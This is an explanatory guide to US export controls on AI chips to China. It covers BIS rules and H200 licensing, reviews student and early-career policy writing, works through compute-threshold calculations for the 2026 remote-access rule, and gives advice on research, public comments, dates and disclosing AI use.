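In December 2025, McGuire warned about what would happen if China received three million H200s in 2026. Sellers applied to export 3.4 million chips, including AMD's, so his figure was close to the number they wanted to sell. But Nvidia's known deliveries are only 2 or 3 percent of his figure.

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that sellers requested, close to the 900,000 that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had calculated as the most the BIS rule would initially allow. Beijing then kept most of the approved chips out of the mainland. The fact that few of the requested chips got in is a poor defense of American policy, because Beijing's limits prevented most of the harm that McGuire feared, and Chinese officials could lift those limits whenever they decide they need the chips. It is equally bad for the commercial case, since the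 promised revenue depends on the same officials.

### What would settle it

The most useful missing document is an updated set of BIS tables showing how many chips each buyer has received and where they are. It would resolve the conflict over the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and show whether companies moved their allowances abroad. Nvidia's revenue figures can't replace it, because AMD also has licenses and sales figures don't show where buyers installed the chips.

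Beijing would have to stop limiting imports for a while before anyone could tell whether Chinese companies depend on Nvidia. If Alibaba and ByteDance then bought H200s even though Huawei had comparable chips available at a similar price, that would be good evidence of a lasting attachment to Nvidia's software. Buying H200s only because Huawei had sold out would show a shortage.

AMD is a better test than Nvidia of the claim that export controls reduce American research, because it is much smaller and has less spare cash. It expected the April 2025 restrictions to cost it about $1.5 billion in sales that year, roughly 6 percent of its 2024 revenue. If AMD cut or delayed chip projects after losing Chinese orders while comparable companies did not, that would be the first solid example of the effect. Nvidia would become a useful test too if American spending on data centers fell, because Chinese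 orders would then use capacity that no one else wanted.

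## What students and early-career writers have published on the controls

Students and recent graduates have written about most of these disputes, and much of their work is now old enough to check against events. Several of their arguments have held up well. Most of the pieces contain a mistake that the writers could have caught by checking the text of a rule or doing simple arithmetic, but so do some publications by established law firms and think tanks.

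### A student essay on enforcement

In *Chips and Consequences*, Mokhtari-Dizaji asks whether the US government can sustain the controls as they expand. She wrote the essay for the student-run Cornell Policy Review as a sophomore studying public policy at Cornell. Her sources are mostly government documents, Congressional Research Service reports and news stories.

Her most useful argument is that analysts should judge the controls by China's costs and production volumes, not by whether it can make one good chip. She cites an estimate that fewer than half of the chips produced for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro were usable, compared with about 90 percent at leading chipmakers. Evidence from 2026 supports her, since Huawei can make a capable AI chip but the total computing power it produces is only a small fraction of Nvidia's.

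She concludes that enforcing the existing rules will matter more than adding new ones. She was right that enforcement was weak, but BIS also kept writing rules, including the broad one of November 2026.

The essay is less reliable on the rules themselves. She calls the AI Diffusion Rule a proposal, but BIS issued it as an interim final rule and announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. She was writing well after that announcement, since she cites the January 2026 proclamation on chip tariffs, but she doesn't mention that week's decision to consider H200 sales to China. She also writes that in 2023 BIS replaced a single benchmark with several, including one for how components work together. That is nearly backwards, because the 2022 test already had two conditions, and BIS dropped the one on link speed in 2023.

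### A team brief on three options

The Institute for Youth in Policy publishes briefs by small teams of students. *U.S.-China Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (July 25, 2026), one of these briefs, compares three policies. It rates targeted chip controls, with case-by-case licensing for midrange chips, as highly feasible, and both subsidies for American chip factories and joint enforcement with allies as moderately feasible.

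Under the first option, the team wants officials to close loopholes "like cloud-based remote access to US chips hosted overseas." BIS issued its remote-access rule less than four months later. The loophole was important, but the team was not the first to notice it. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, and the Institute for Security and Technology wrote in February that Congress was increasingly interested in restricting cloud access.

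The team also expects case-by-case licensing to win back some Chinese revenue for American companies. That policy had been in force for six months when the brief came out, and eleven days earlier the head of BIS had told Congress that H200 shipments were "trivial". The team doesn't consider that Beijing might refuse the chips. The brief's 13 references include no BIS rule.

A brief with several options should end by choosing among them. This one recommends more domestic production and more cooperation with allies, but does not return to the option the team rated most feasible.

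### Two law journal articles

In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) asks whether the Export Control Reform Act supports controls on AI chips and software. Her article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal is a student note, a long piece of legal research with hundreds of footnotes. She was a Berkeley law student due to graduate in 2026 and had served as an aircraft maintenance officer in the Marine Corps.

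She first explains why courts usually side with the agencies that control exports. A company that wants to sue has to show either that the government has waived its legal immunity or that officials exceeded their powers. To win, it generally has to prove a violation of a fundamental right. Otherwise judges ask only whether the agency had a rational basis and followed the correct procedure.

She found one case that challenged the 2018 Act. The government had fined FedEx for carrying packages of controlled goods, and FedEx argued that the rules forced it to "police the content of its packages on an almost infinitely broad scale". A trial court ruled against FedEx in 2020, holding that purely economic burdens did not affect its fundamental rights, and FedEx lost its appeal in 2022. A data center owner who challenged the November 2026 rule because of its cost would therefore probably lose. The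 case is less helpful on whether renting out a chip counts as exporting it, because FedEx was moving physical packages.

Cremean then applies three factors that the Act tells agencies to consider before they control an emerging technology: how the technology is developing abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. She concludes that chip controls have limited short-term benefits and could backfire, and that most controls on AI software would not work. She wants any controls to be narrow.

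The government became less cautious about software than Cremean had found it. In June 2026 it imposed controls on two Anthropic models, during what HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) called a "sudden and significant policy shift". The Commerce Department later reversed its ban on one of them, Fable 5, but an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that the episode had damaged foreign users' trust. By then, the Japanese company Sakana was advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The advertisement supports Cremean's warning that broad controls send customers to foreign suppliers, although it doesn't show how many switched.

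One of her main figures on cost is wrong. She writes that American semiconductor companies lost $130 billion in market value after the October 2022 controls, but the New York Fed study she cites measured the effect of listing individual Chinese customers, across many industries.

Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, cites the same study more carefully, for its findings that suppliers faced tighter borrowing terms and had difficulty finding new customers. He was a law student at New York University, and his article appeared in the university's Journal of International Law and Politics. Writing in May 2025, he accepts the US government's aim of slowing Chinese technology but concludes that the controls may defeat their own purpose by cutting American research budgets and giving Chinese companies and their government a common goal.

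His best evidence for the second effect is the case of ZTE, a Chinese telecom company that American controls nearly bankrupted in 2018. He argues that this led Chinese officials to expect more controls. But he also shows that China's response could be wasteful. In 2020, some 22,000 Chinese firms registered as chip companies to qualify for subsidies, and many of them were really in other businesses, such as seafood or online gambling.

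The argument that the controls will reduce chip companies' research has held up less well. Steinfeld notes that American chip companies spend an average of 18.75 percent of their revenue on research, and he fears a "death spiral" of falling sales and falling research. But Nvidia's research budget, about 7 percent of its revenue, kept growing as its Chinese business shrank. Smaller companies may still be at risk.

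Writing in May 2025, he was right that China might retaliate through minerals, as it did with its rare-earth controls that October. But his claim that rescinding the controls "in any way is a political dead end" was wrong. BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule that same month, and the administration later reopened H20 sales and approved the H200, as Feith recounts.

Steinfeld also misreads some licensing data. BIS approved 71 percent of the license applications for China that it reviewed in 2022, and he takes this as a sign that the system is leaky and that BIS may be unsure how to apply its rules. But by value, his own figures give an approval rate of only 55 percent, and they cover all controlled products, so they are weak evidence about advanced chips.

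### Work from fellowships and research jobs

Angela Wang and Isabella Delach wrote *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, about the Chinese debate over buying Nvidia's H200 chips, while they were student analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used Chinese state newspapers and business media to reconstruct both sides. Supporters said Chinese companies needed the chips to train models faster. Opponents feared another sudden cutoff, harm to Chinese chipmakers, hidden security flaws and dependence on Nvidia's software.

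Wang and Delach found that the most authoritative commentary leaned toward self-reliance. Beijing later admitted only a small share of the chips that BIS had approved, which fits their finding. They studied a question that American advocates of sales largely neglected, using sources that many American analysts can't read. Official newspapers were a good guide in this case, though they don't necessarily show how officials make decisions.

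Wang and Delach describe the H200 as available to China in July 2025, but the chip under discussion then was almost certainly the H20. They also write that Beijing authorized three companies to buy 400,000 H200s in early 2026, but in June Sam Bresnick wrote for Perry World House that the Chinese government had not yet approved any H200 imports. Beijing may have given conditional approval first, but the 400,000 figure needs checking before anyone repeats it.

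*High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026), the most technical piece, covers how China still gets high-bandwidth memory and the tools to make it. In one scheme it describes, Taiwanese companies attached Samsung memory loosely to simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. Erich Grunewald is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Raghav Akula was a Georgetown student who had held a 2025 fellowship there, according to his AI Frontiers profile.

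They also estimate China's own production, and they state their assumptions clearly enough for a reader to check the result. The AI Frontiers article gives an output of 7 million memory dies in 2026, eight stacks of memory per AI chip, and a 70 percent success rate in packaging:

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 610,000 AI chips

This matches their figure of about 600,000 only if the 7 million are stacks. A die is one layer of a stack, and at eight dies per stack, 7 million dies would be enough for fewer than 80,000 chips. "Dies" is therefore probably a mistake for "stacks".

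Even with that correction, Grunewald and Akula's estimate looks too high next to the later figure of about 240,000 from Epoch AI, which shares their premise that memory limits Huawei's production. The two had called their own figures "highly uncertain".

The paper closest to the case for more trade is *Resilience Without Decoupling* (Mayar, 2026). Mustafa Mayar wrote it as a Marcellus fellow at the John Quincy Adams Society, which favors a restrained foreign policy. He thinks American policy confuses the goal of securing the country's own chip supply with that of denying China a few technologies with military importance. He would reserve the strictest controls for frontier capabilities, such as advanced chipmaking tools and design software, and preserve civilian trade where the security case for restricting it is weak.

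The distinction is useful because a new factory in Arizona doesn't stop a shipment to Shanghai. But the H200 is a hard case for Mayar's approach. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes the chip as less advanced than the best American technology but significantly better than what China can get at home. Mayar doesn't say in his summary which comparison should decide whether a chip is at the frontier. The November 2026 rule went against his advice by requiring licenses for five more countries, including for purely civilian customers.

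### What each form does well

| Form | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Student essay | Introduces the subject quickly | Often relies on other people's summaries of the rules |
| Team brief | Makes the writers compare alternatives | Can end without a choice |
| Law journal article | Explains statutes and cases, with a source for nearly every claim | Can go out of date before publication |
| Specialist article | Can add new evidence or a new estimate | Needs technical knowledge or a foreign language |
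| Fellowship paper | Develops one argument at length, with guidance | May reflect the host organization's outlook |

Delay is a serious problem for law journals. Cremean last visited many of her online sources in April 2025, and the journal was still preparing her text for print in late November. The delay did not hurt her account of the FedEx case, but her survey of AI regulation ended with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had abandoned between those dates.

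A thesis gives its author the most room but may have the fewest readers. In *U.S. Export Control Policies on China's Semiconductor Industry*, a master's thesis written in Chinese at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, Chen (2025) spends 231 pages on how the controls developed under Presidents Trump and Biden and how they affected China's industry. The university's library recorded 656 views and 29 downloads of the thesis. A short post can reach more readers. Cremean, for example, cites one from the Young Leaders blog of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, when she explains the foreign direct product rule.

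### Competitions, fellowships and outlets

Entrants answering the export-control prompt in Berkeley AI Safety Initiative's *US AI Policy Hackathon* (2026) had to propose a policy that would improve American national security over time. Students at US universities and graduates of the past year could enter in teams of two if they were at least 18. Teams had from January 23 to February 1 to submit an executive summary. Only finalists wrote a full brief, which they presented in Berkeley on March 1. The organizers offered more than $4,000 in prizes and paid finalists' travel costs, but their terms did not mention publication. Because teams submitted only a summary in the first round, a clear idea probably counted for more than thorough evidence.

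The Asia-Pacific Democracy Initiative's *AI Policy Hackathon* offers more help with publishing, in the form of promised mentoring. The group is youth-led and works in the United States, South Korea and Japan. One of the hackathon's three tracks includes export controls. Entrants write a two-page memo and prepare five slides, which judges score equally on feasibility, technical accuracy, impact and clarity. The prizes are $10,000 in credits for AI and cloud services. The group has not announced dates.

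The Marcellus fellowship suits someone who wants to write a longer paper. Fellows spend eleven weeks on a policy analysis, an op-ed and a one-page memo, according to the John Quincy Adams Society's *Our Spring 2026 Marcellus Policy Fellows* (2026). The program is virtual (University of Chicago, *Marcellus Policy Fellowship*). According to older listings, which may be out of date, it is open to students and people with up to two years of work experience (University of Colorado Boulder, *Marcellus Policy Fellowship*, 2023) and pays a $750 stipend (University of Rhode Island, *Marcellus Policy Fellowship*). The society received a record number of applications for its fall 2026 group.

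Writers can also pitch directly to AI Frontiers. It asks for expert insight, so it would help a newcomer to offer a narrow question or find an experienced coauthor, as Akula did. Law students can try journals that publish student notes, such as Georgetown's national security law journal. In April 2026 it published *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026), which shows that its editors are interested in the chip dispute.

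## How to research and write a piece on the controls

A writer who has chosen an outlet still needs a question that evidence can answer. "Do export controls work?" is too vague, because two people can agree on every fact about chips and still answer it differently. The writer can make it answerable by specifying which aim of the controls to assess, how to measure success, what period to cover and what to compare the results with.

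For example, if the November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to slow Chinese frontier AI, a writer could compare Chinese companies that rented most of their chips abroad with those that had enough at home. The writer would measure the months between each company's major models, in the two years before and the two years after November 19, 2026, and check whether that gap grew more for the renters. If it grew from 6 months to 10 for the renters and from 6 to 7 for the others, the best estimate of the rule's effect would be 3 months, because whatever delayed the others by a month probably delayed the renters too. With only three or four companies in each group, one late model could change the result, so the writer should list every release date and sort the companies before looking at the dates. Nobody can answer the question before late 2028, but a writer could publish it now with a forecast.

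A writer can easily forget to compare what happened under the controls with what would have happened without them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a paper on how far AI can improve without more computing power, notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and performed no better despite using better chips. The paper infers that export controls "cannot completely prevent" China from building models near the frontier. That is true, but officials never promised complete prevention, and one model can't show what DeepSeek would have built without the controls. The models' designs also help explain the elevenfold difference in hours. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for each token, while V3 uses only 37 billion, about an eleventh as many. The paper lists V3's design among the likely causes.

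### What each kind of source can prove

| Source | Good evidence of | Poor evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Register text | What a rule requires, from what date, and the agency's stated reasons | Whether companies obey it or BIS enforces it |
| Public comment | What a company or group asked for | Whether its predictions are right |
| Congressional Research Service report | What a law provides and how Congress came to pass it | Anything that happened after the report's date |
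| Court filing | What prosecutors allege, or what a defendant admits in a plea | How much smuggling there is in total |
| Company filing | Revenue, write-offs and risks the company must disclose | Where the chips ended up |
| Trade data | The declared type and value of goods crossing a border | Which chip was in the box and who used it |
| Think-tank estimate | A plausible range under stated assumptions | An exact count |
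| News report | What officials and companies said or did | The exact scope of a rule |

The January 2026 rule on the H200, for example, proves that the Bureau of Industry and Security changed how it reviews license applications, but not that any chips reached China. Licensing records would help with that, but they become public mainly through Congress, as the tables Mast released did. This is because the Export Control Reform Act entitles the chairs and senior minority members of the relevant committees to request them. Senator Elizabeth Warren used that power in a July 17 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). It is therefore worth searching committee websites for such records before writing that none exist.

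Writers should look up how a think tank arrived at each number they cite, even in a well-known dataset. Epoch AI's *models over 1e25 flop* says that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but labels the figure low-precision and explains that it comes from the model's benchmark scores. A student who plotted such figures against benchmark scores to show that computing power improves models would be making a circular argument.

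Translated quotations need similar care. In the version Alperovitch gave Congress, DeepSeek's founder blamed "the embargo on high-end chips". *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The meaning is close, but anyone whose argument depends on the word "embargo" needs to check the Chinese interview.

### Who paid for the research

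Many writers on the controls use Epoch AI's estimates, so its funding makes a good test case. Epoch AI's *support us* page lists donors with dates and amounts, but leaves out donations below $70,000. The largest grants shown come from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also supports much AI safety work. It gave $2.74 million in March 2026 for the group's public tracker of data centers and $22.7 million that October for general support.

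But a donor list doesn't cover paid work. According to Epoch AI's *what is epoch*, OpenAI commissioned the group's best-known mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. So a funding check should include an organization's pages about its projects and clients. For American nonprofits, annual tax returns show income and executive pay, though usually not donors' names. Companies and trade associations that lobby Congress file quarterly reports listing the bills they lobbied on.

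Funding alone doesn't make an estimate wrong, but it is a reason to check more carefully, especially if the finding suits the funder and outsiders can't reproduce it. Epoch AI lets anyone download its data free, so its estimates are easier to test than those of a firm that sells its data to subscribers. A writer who relies on one organization for most of an argument should say in the text, in half a sentence, who funds that organization.

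### Checking a news report against the rule

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, covered the remote-access rule the day BIS released it. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) wrote that the rule restricts exports to "overseas data centers in countries under U.S. arms embargoes".

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license for chips going to data centers, "wherever located", that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in embargoed countries or Macau. Chips going to a data center outside those places can therefore require a license because of where the data center's customers are headquartered.

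The quickest way to see the difference is to try a case, such as the Osaka company described earlier that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer. The new restriction wouldn't apply by Johnson's account, since Japan is not under an arms embargo, but the rule's text requires the exporter to have a license. Exporters already needed a license to send H100s to a data center in China, so Johnson's version would have changed very little, and a summary that makes a major rule look pointless is probably wrong.

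Johnson's article has two smaller problems. It says companies with pending or ongoing chip sales get 90 days, but the rule gives that time to data centers already serving the restricted customers. It also refers to putting AI chips on an arms embargo list, but Country Group D:5 is a list of countries. The article correctly names the five additional countries, and a careful reader could have caught the main error from its quotation of the rule's phrase "companies headquartered in countries of concern".

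Other reporters described the location correctly that day. Stan wrote that the requirement covered any data center, anywhere, and the summary of *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) refers to data centers around the world. But a writer shouldn't settle the matter by counting articles, because reporters often work from the same press release. The rule runs to 132 pages, but the two sentences needed to check the point are in its opening summary and background. An accurate version would be: "Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center in any foreign country if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo."

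### What the 12 million TPP threshold permits

The threshold of 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP equals about 758 H100s. (Strictly, the limit is 757, since 758 have a combined score of 12,000,656.) A useful next step is to calculate what a Chinese company could train on that many chips. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Assume that training uses 40 percent of that speed and runs without a break for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

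758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) supplies a model for comparison. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, this comes to:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
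| 90 days at the threshold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 90 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 127 days |
| xAI's Grok 4, 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 53 years |
| A frontier model in 2026 | about 1.3 × 10²⁷ | about 137 years |

The Grok 4 figure was the largest training run known to Epoch AI as of September 2026. Developers rarely publish such numbers, so there may well have been larger runs. The last figure comes from *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author thinks the figure probably describes Anthropic's Mythos 5. A brief should label it as one person's estimate. Even if the estimate is three times too high, the threshold is far below the compute needed to train a frontier model from scratch.

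A writer can check the 40 percent assumption against DeepSeek's records. The company reports 2.664 million chip-hours for the main part of V3's training. Dividing V3's operations by that time gives about 343 trillion operations a second per chip, or 35 percent of the 16-bit peak. At that rate, 90 days at the threshold would produce 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations, so the assumption is slightly high but reasonable. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. A company that got 40 percent of the 8-bit peak would reach 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in the same 90 days.

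Other assumptions matter more. One is how long the customer uses the chips. The threshold limits how many they can use at once but not for how long, so a full year would allow about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times V3's total. Another is that methods don't improve. If developers need 2.7 times less computation each year for the same result, as one measurement suggests, 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 would achieve what took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ two years earlier, though small runs may benefit less.

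The calculation also assumes that the company trains its model from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent turning V3 into R1 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 758 chips. A company that starts from a published model could therefore do a lot of useful training below the threshold. A careful writer would say that the rule prevents large training runs from scratch at a single site or linked sites, rather than all training by Chinese companies on rented American chips.

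### Four small studies

One or two people could finish any of these in a semester with free data.

1. **Code the comments on an earlier rule.** BIS took comments on its January 2025 foundry rule until March 14, 2025, in docket BIS-2024-0055. A researcher could record who wrote each comment and what it asked for, then check which requests appear in the November 2026 rule. Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) is a typical long entry that mixes general remarks with specific requests, so the researcher needs a rule for what counts as a request. Two people should code the same sample. If each marks 90 percent of comments as opposed, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance, so 90 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. And a change that matches a request doesn't prove that the comment caused it.

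2. **Score old forecasts.** Epoch AI's *model counts* projected about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and analysts have made many dated predictions about Huawei's output. The researcher has to write down what would count as a hit before checking. In August 2026, for example, a Tom's Hardware headline said that officials could share the remote-access rule with industry "as soon as September". BIS released it in November, but that doesn't settle whether companies saw a draft earlier. Epoch AI counts only notable models whose training it can estimate, so a low count in January could mean that developers had become more secretive.

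3. **Measure press accuracy.** Collect 30 articles on the November 2026 rule and check each on the same five points: where the data centers are, who the customers are, the threshold, who gets 90 days, and which five countries need licenses. Leaving out a point is not an error, and ten copies of one wire story count as one article. Editors also correct stories, so the researcher should save each page on the day of coding.

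4. **Track revisions to data center estimates.** Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* is a public log of changes to its tracker. On November 6, 2026, the group lowered its estimate for a Huawei site at Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents and its projection for the site from 168,000 to 141,000. A researcher could test whether estimates for Chinese sites usually go down. Some changes reflect new construction, not a corrected mistake. It would also be wrong to read China's share of world computing power from this database. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46 percent of deployed capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, and it admits smaller sites outside the United States than inside.

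### One finding in four forms

The finding about the threshold could go into a brief, an opinion article, a law note or a public comment, but each has different requirements.

A brief is for someone who has to make a decision. A brief for a congressional office might compare keeping the threshold, lowering it, or adding a limit on total chip-hours. It would estimate what each option permits, identify who would have to enforce it, and recommend one. The calculation belongs in a short box or an appendix, with the answer in the first paragraph.

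An opinion article usually runs 700 or 800 words, which leaves room for only one claim, and it needs a reason to appear that week. The February 17, 2027 deadline for existing data centers would be a good reason. The writer might argue that the rule targets the wrong kind of training, since a company needs few chips to improve a published model. The writer can leave out most of the arithmetic, but should keep it ready for the editor.

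A student writing a law note would hardly use the calculation. The main question would be whether Congress gave BIS the power to regulate rented computing through the chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* is a starting point. BIS had long held that a company did not export software by hosting it on an American server for foreign users, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. The student could ask how much of that position survives, and whether a new rental contract is a "transfer" when no chip moves. The note would also need to address the strongest opposing reading.

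A public comment asks an agency to change particular words in a rule. It is the only one of the four forms that the agency has invited, and a student can file one without an editor's approval.

### Commenting on the November 2026 rule

The docket for the remote-access rule is open for comments until January 19, 2027. BIS set the deadline at 60 days after publication, which would be January 18, but that is a federal holiday and the law firm Morrison Foerster lists the deadline as January 19, so it is safer to file early.

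Commenters submit through regulations.gov under the ID BIS-2026-0628, which is easy to confuse with the rule's internal docket number, 261116-0005. BIS asks them to cite RIN 0694-AK50 and to name the file after the person or organization commenting. It will publish the comment, so the file shouldn't include a private address or phone number.

Comments don't suspend the rule, which is already in force, but they can affect the next one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the October 2023 rules addressed comments on the October 2022 rules. BIS doesn't always invite comments. It issued the January 2026 policy on the H200 as a final rule, and its Federal Register entry for the policy shows no comment period and no comments.

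*Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the youth organization Encode Justice, is a good example to follow. It responded to a BIS proposal that AI developers report on their largest models. The proposal set a separate threshold for models "primarily" trained on biological data. The group objected that, under this wording, the threshold would apply to a model trained on 100 units of data, 60 of them biological, but not to one trained on 200 units, 80 of them biological, even though the second used more biological data. The group then offered two ways to rewrite the definition and explained the drawbacks of each.

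Its first footnote, however, gives Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, the title of an order about COVID-19. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but errors like this make an official wonder whether the rest is accurate.

Industry comments are usually blunter. In its comment on the Affiliates Rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) put a numbered list of recommendations on the first page, the first of which was to avoid controls that the United States imposes alone. A student can use the same format without the association's resources.

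Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as the main issues for comment on the remote-access rule. A company that rents 1,500 H100s for 45 days gets the same amount of computation as one that rents 750 for 90 days, but only the larger cluster exceeds the threshold. A commenter could ask BIS to explain why it limits chips and not chip-hours, and propose wording for a limit on both. The commenter should also acknowledge that data centers would then have to keep records of each customer's use over time.

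### Getting the dates right

A single rule can have half a dozen dates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the October 2023 rules on October 17. According to its FAQ, they went on public display on October 18, appeared in the Federal Register on October 25 and took effect on November 17, and comments were due the following January 17. BIS dated its press release on the remote-access rule November 15, 2026, and the rule went on public display on November 16 and took effect on November 19. The phrase "since the rule" is therefore too vague for a study of sales or share prices. Investors may have reacted to the remote-access rule on November 16, but exporters had no new duty until November 19.

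Official documents can also be wrong. When BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, its notice gave the rule's publication date as September 30, 2025 in one place and September 20 in another. The Semiconductor Industry Association's comment dates it to September 29. September 20 is almost certainly a typing error, because it was a Saturday, when the Federal Register doesn't publish. All three references give the same volume and page, 90 FR 47201, so that is the safest way to cite the rule.

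A rule can be in force even if the agency has said it won't enforce a related one. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that companies with Chinese parents needed licenses for advanced chips throughout the pause that BIS announced in May 2025, because that requirement dated from November 2023. A writer in early 2026 could accurately say that BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but would have been wrong to say that Chinese subsidiaries abroad no longer needed a license.

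Web pages change without notice, so writers should save a copy of anything important. Warren says in her letter that BIS posted a guidance document on June 17, 2026, with "fdd", short for foundry due diligence, in the file name, and later renamed it. An archived copy proves that the name changed, but not that BIS removed anything. The text under the old name, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), has a single question, about which chips and computers the May guidance covers, and nothing on foundries. BIS also warns on its home page that its reporting instructions for the remote-access rule may change.

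It helps to mark each claim in a draft with the date it could stop being true. For example, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule runs through January 10, 2027. An article due out that month should say "suspended as of" a particular day, and the writer should check the rule's status again before publication.

### Using AI and saying so

AI tools can translate Chinese articles, find the relevant paragraph in a long rule and do a first round of coding on comments. They also make mistakes that look like careful checking. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, describes a model checking a statement that training DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours and cost about $5.6 million. The model correctly flagged the hours as a thousand times too high, an error a human annotator had missed. But it also wrongly reported that DeepSeek's paper did not give the cost, when the paper's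 first table lists a total of $5.576 million. The final reviewer accepted the model's verdict without mentioning this mistake.

Claims that a document doesn't contain something need particular care because there is no quotation to check, so the writer has to search the document. If a model codes comments for a study, the writer should first code a random sample by hand, then publish how often the model's codes matched their own.

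Outlets and competitions have different rules about AI, so it is best to ask before submitting. A useful disclosure names the tool, what it was used for and how the writer checked the results, so that readers can judge which parts might be wrong. "AI assisted with this article" is too vague for that. A writer might instead say, "I used Claude Opus 5.5 to translate four articles and to sort 120 comments by topic. I sorted 40 of the comments myself first, and the model's topics matched mine on 35. I checked every figure in this article against its source."
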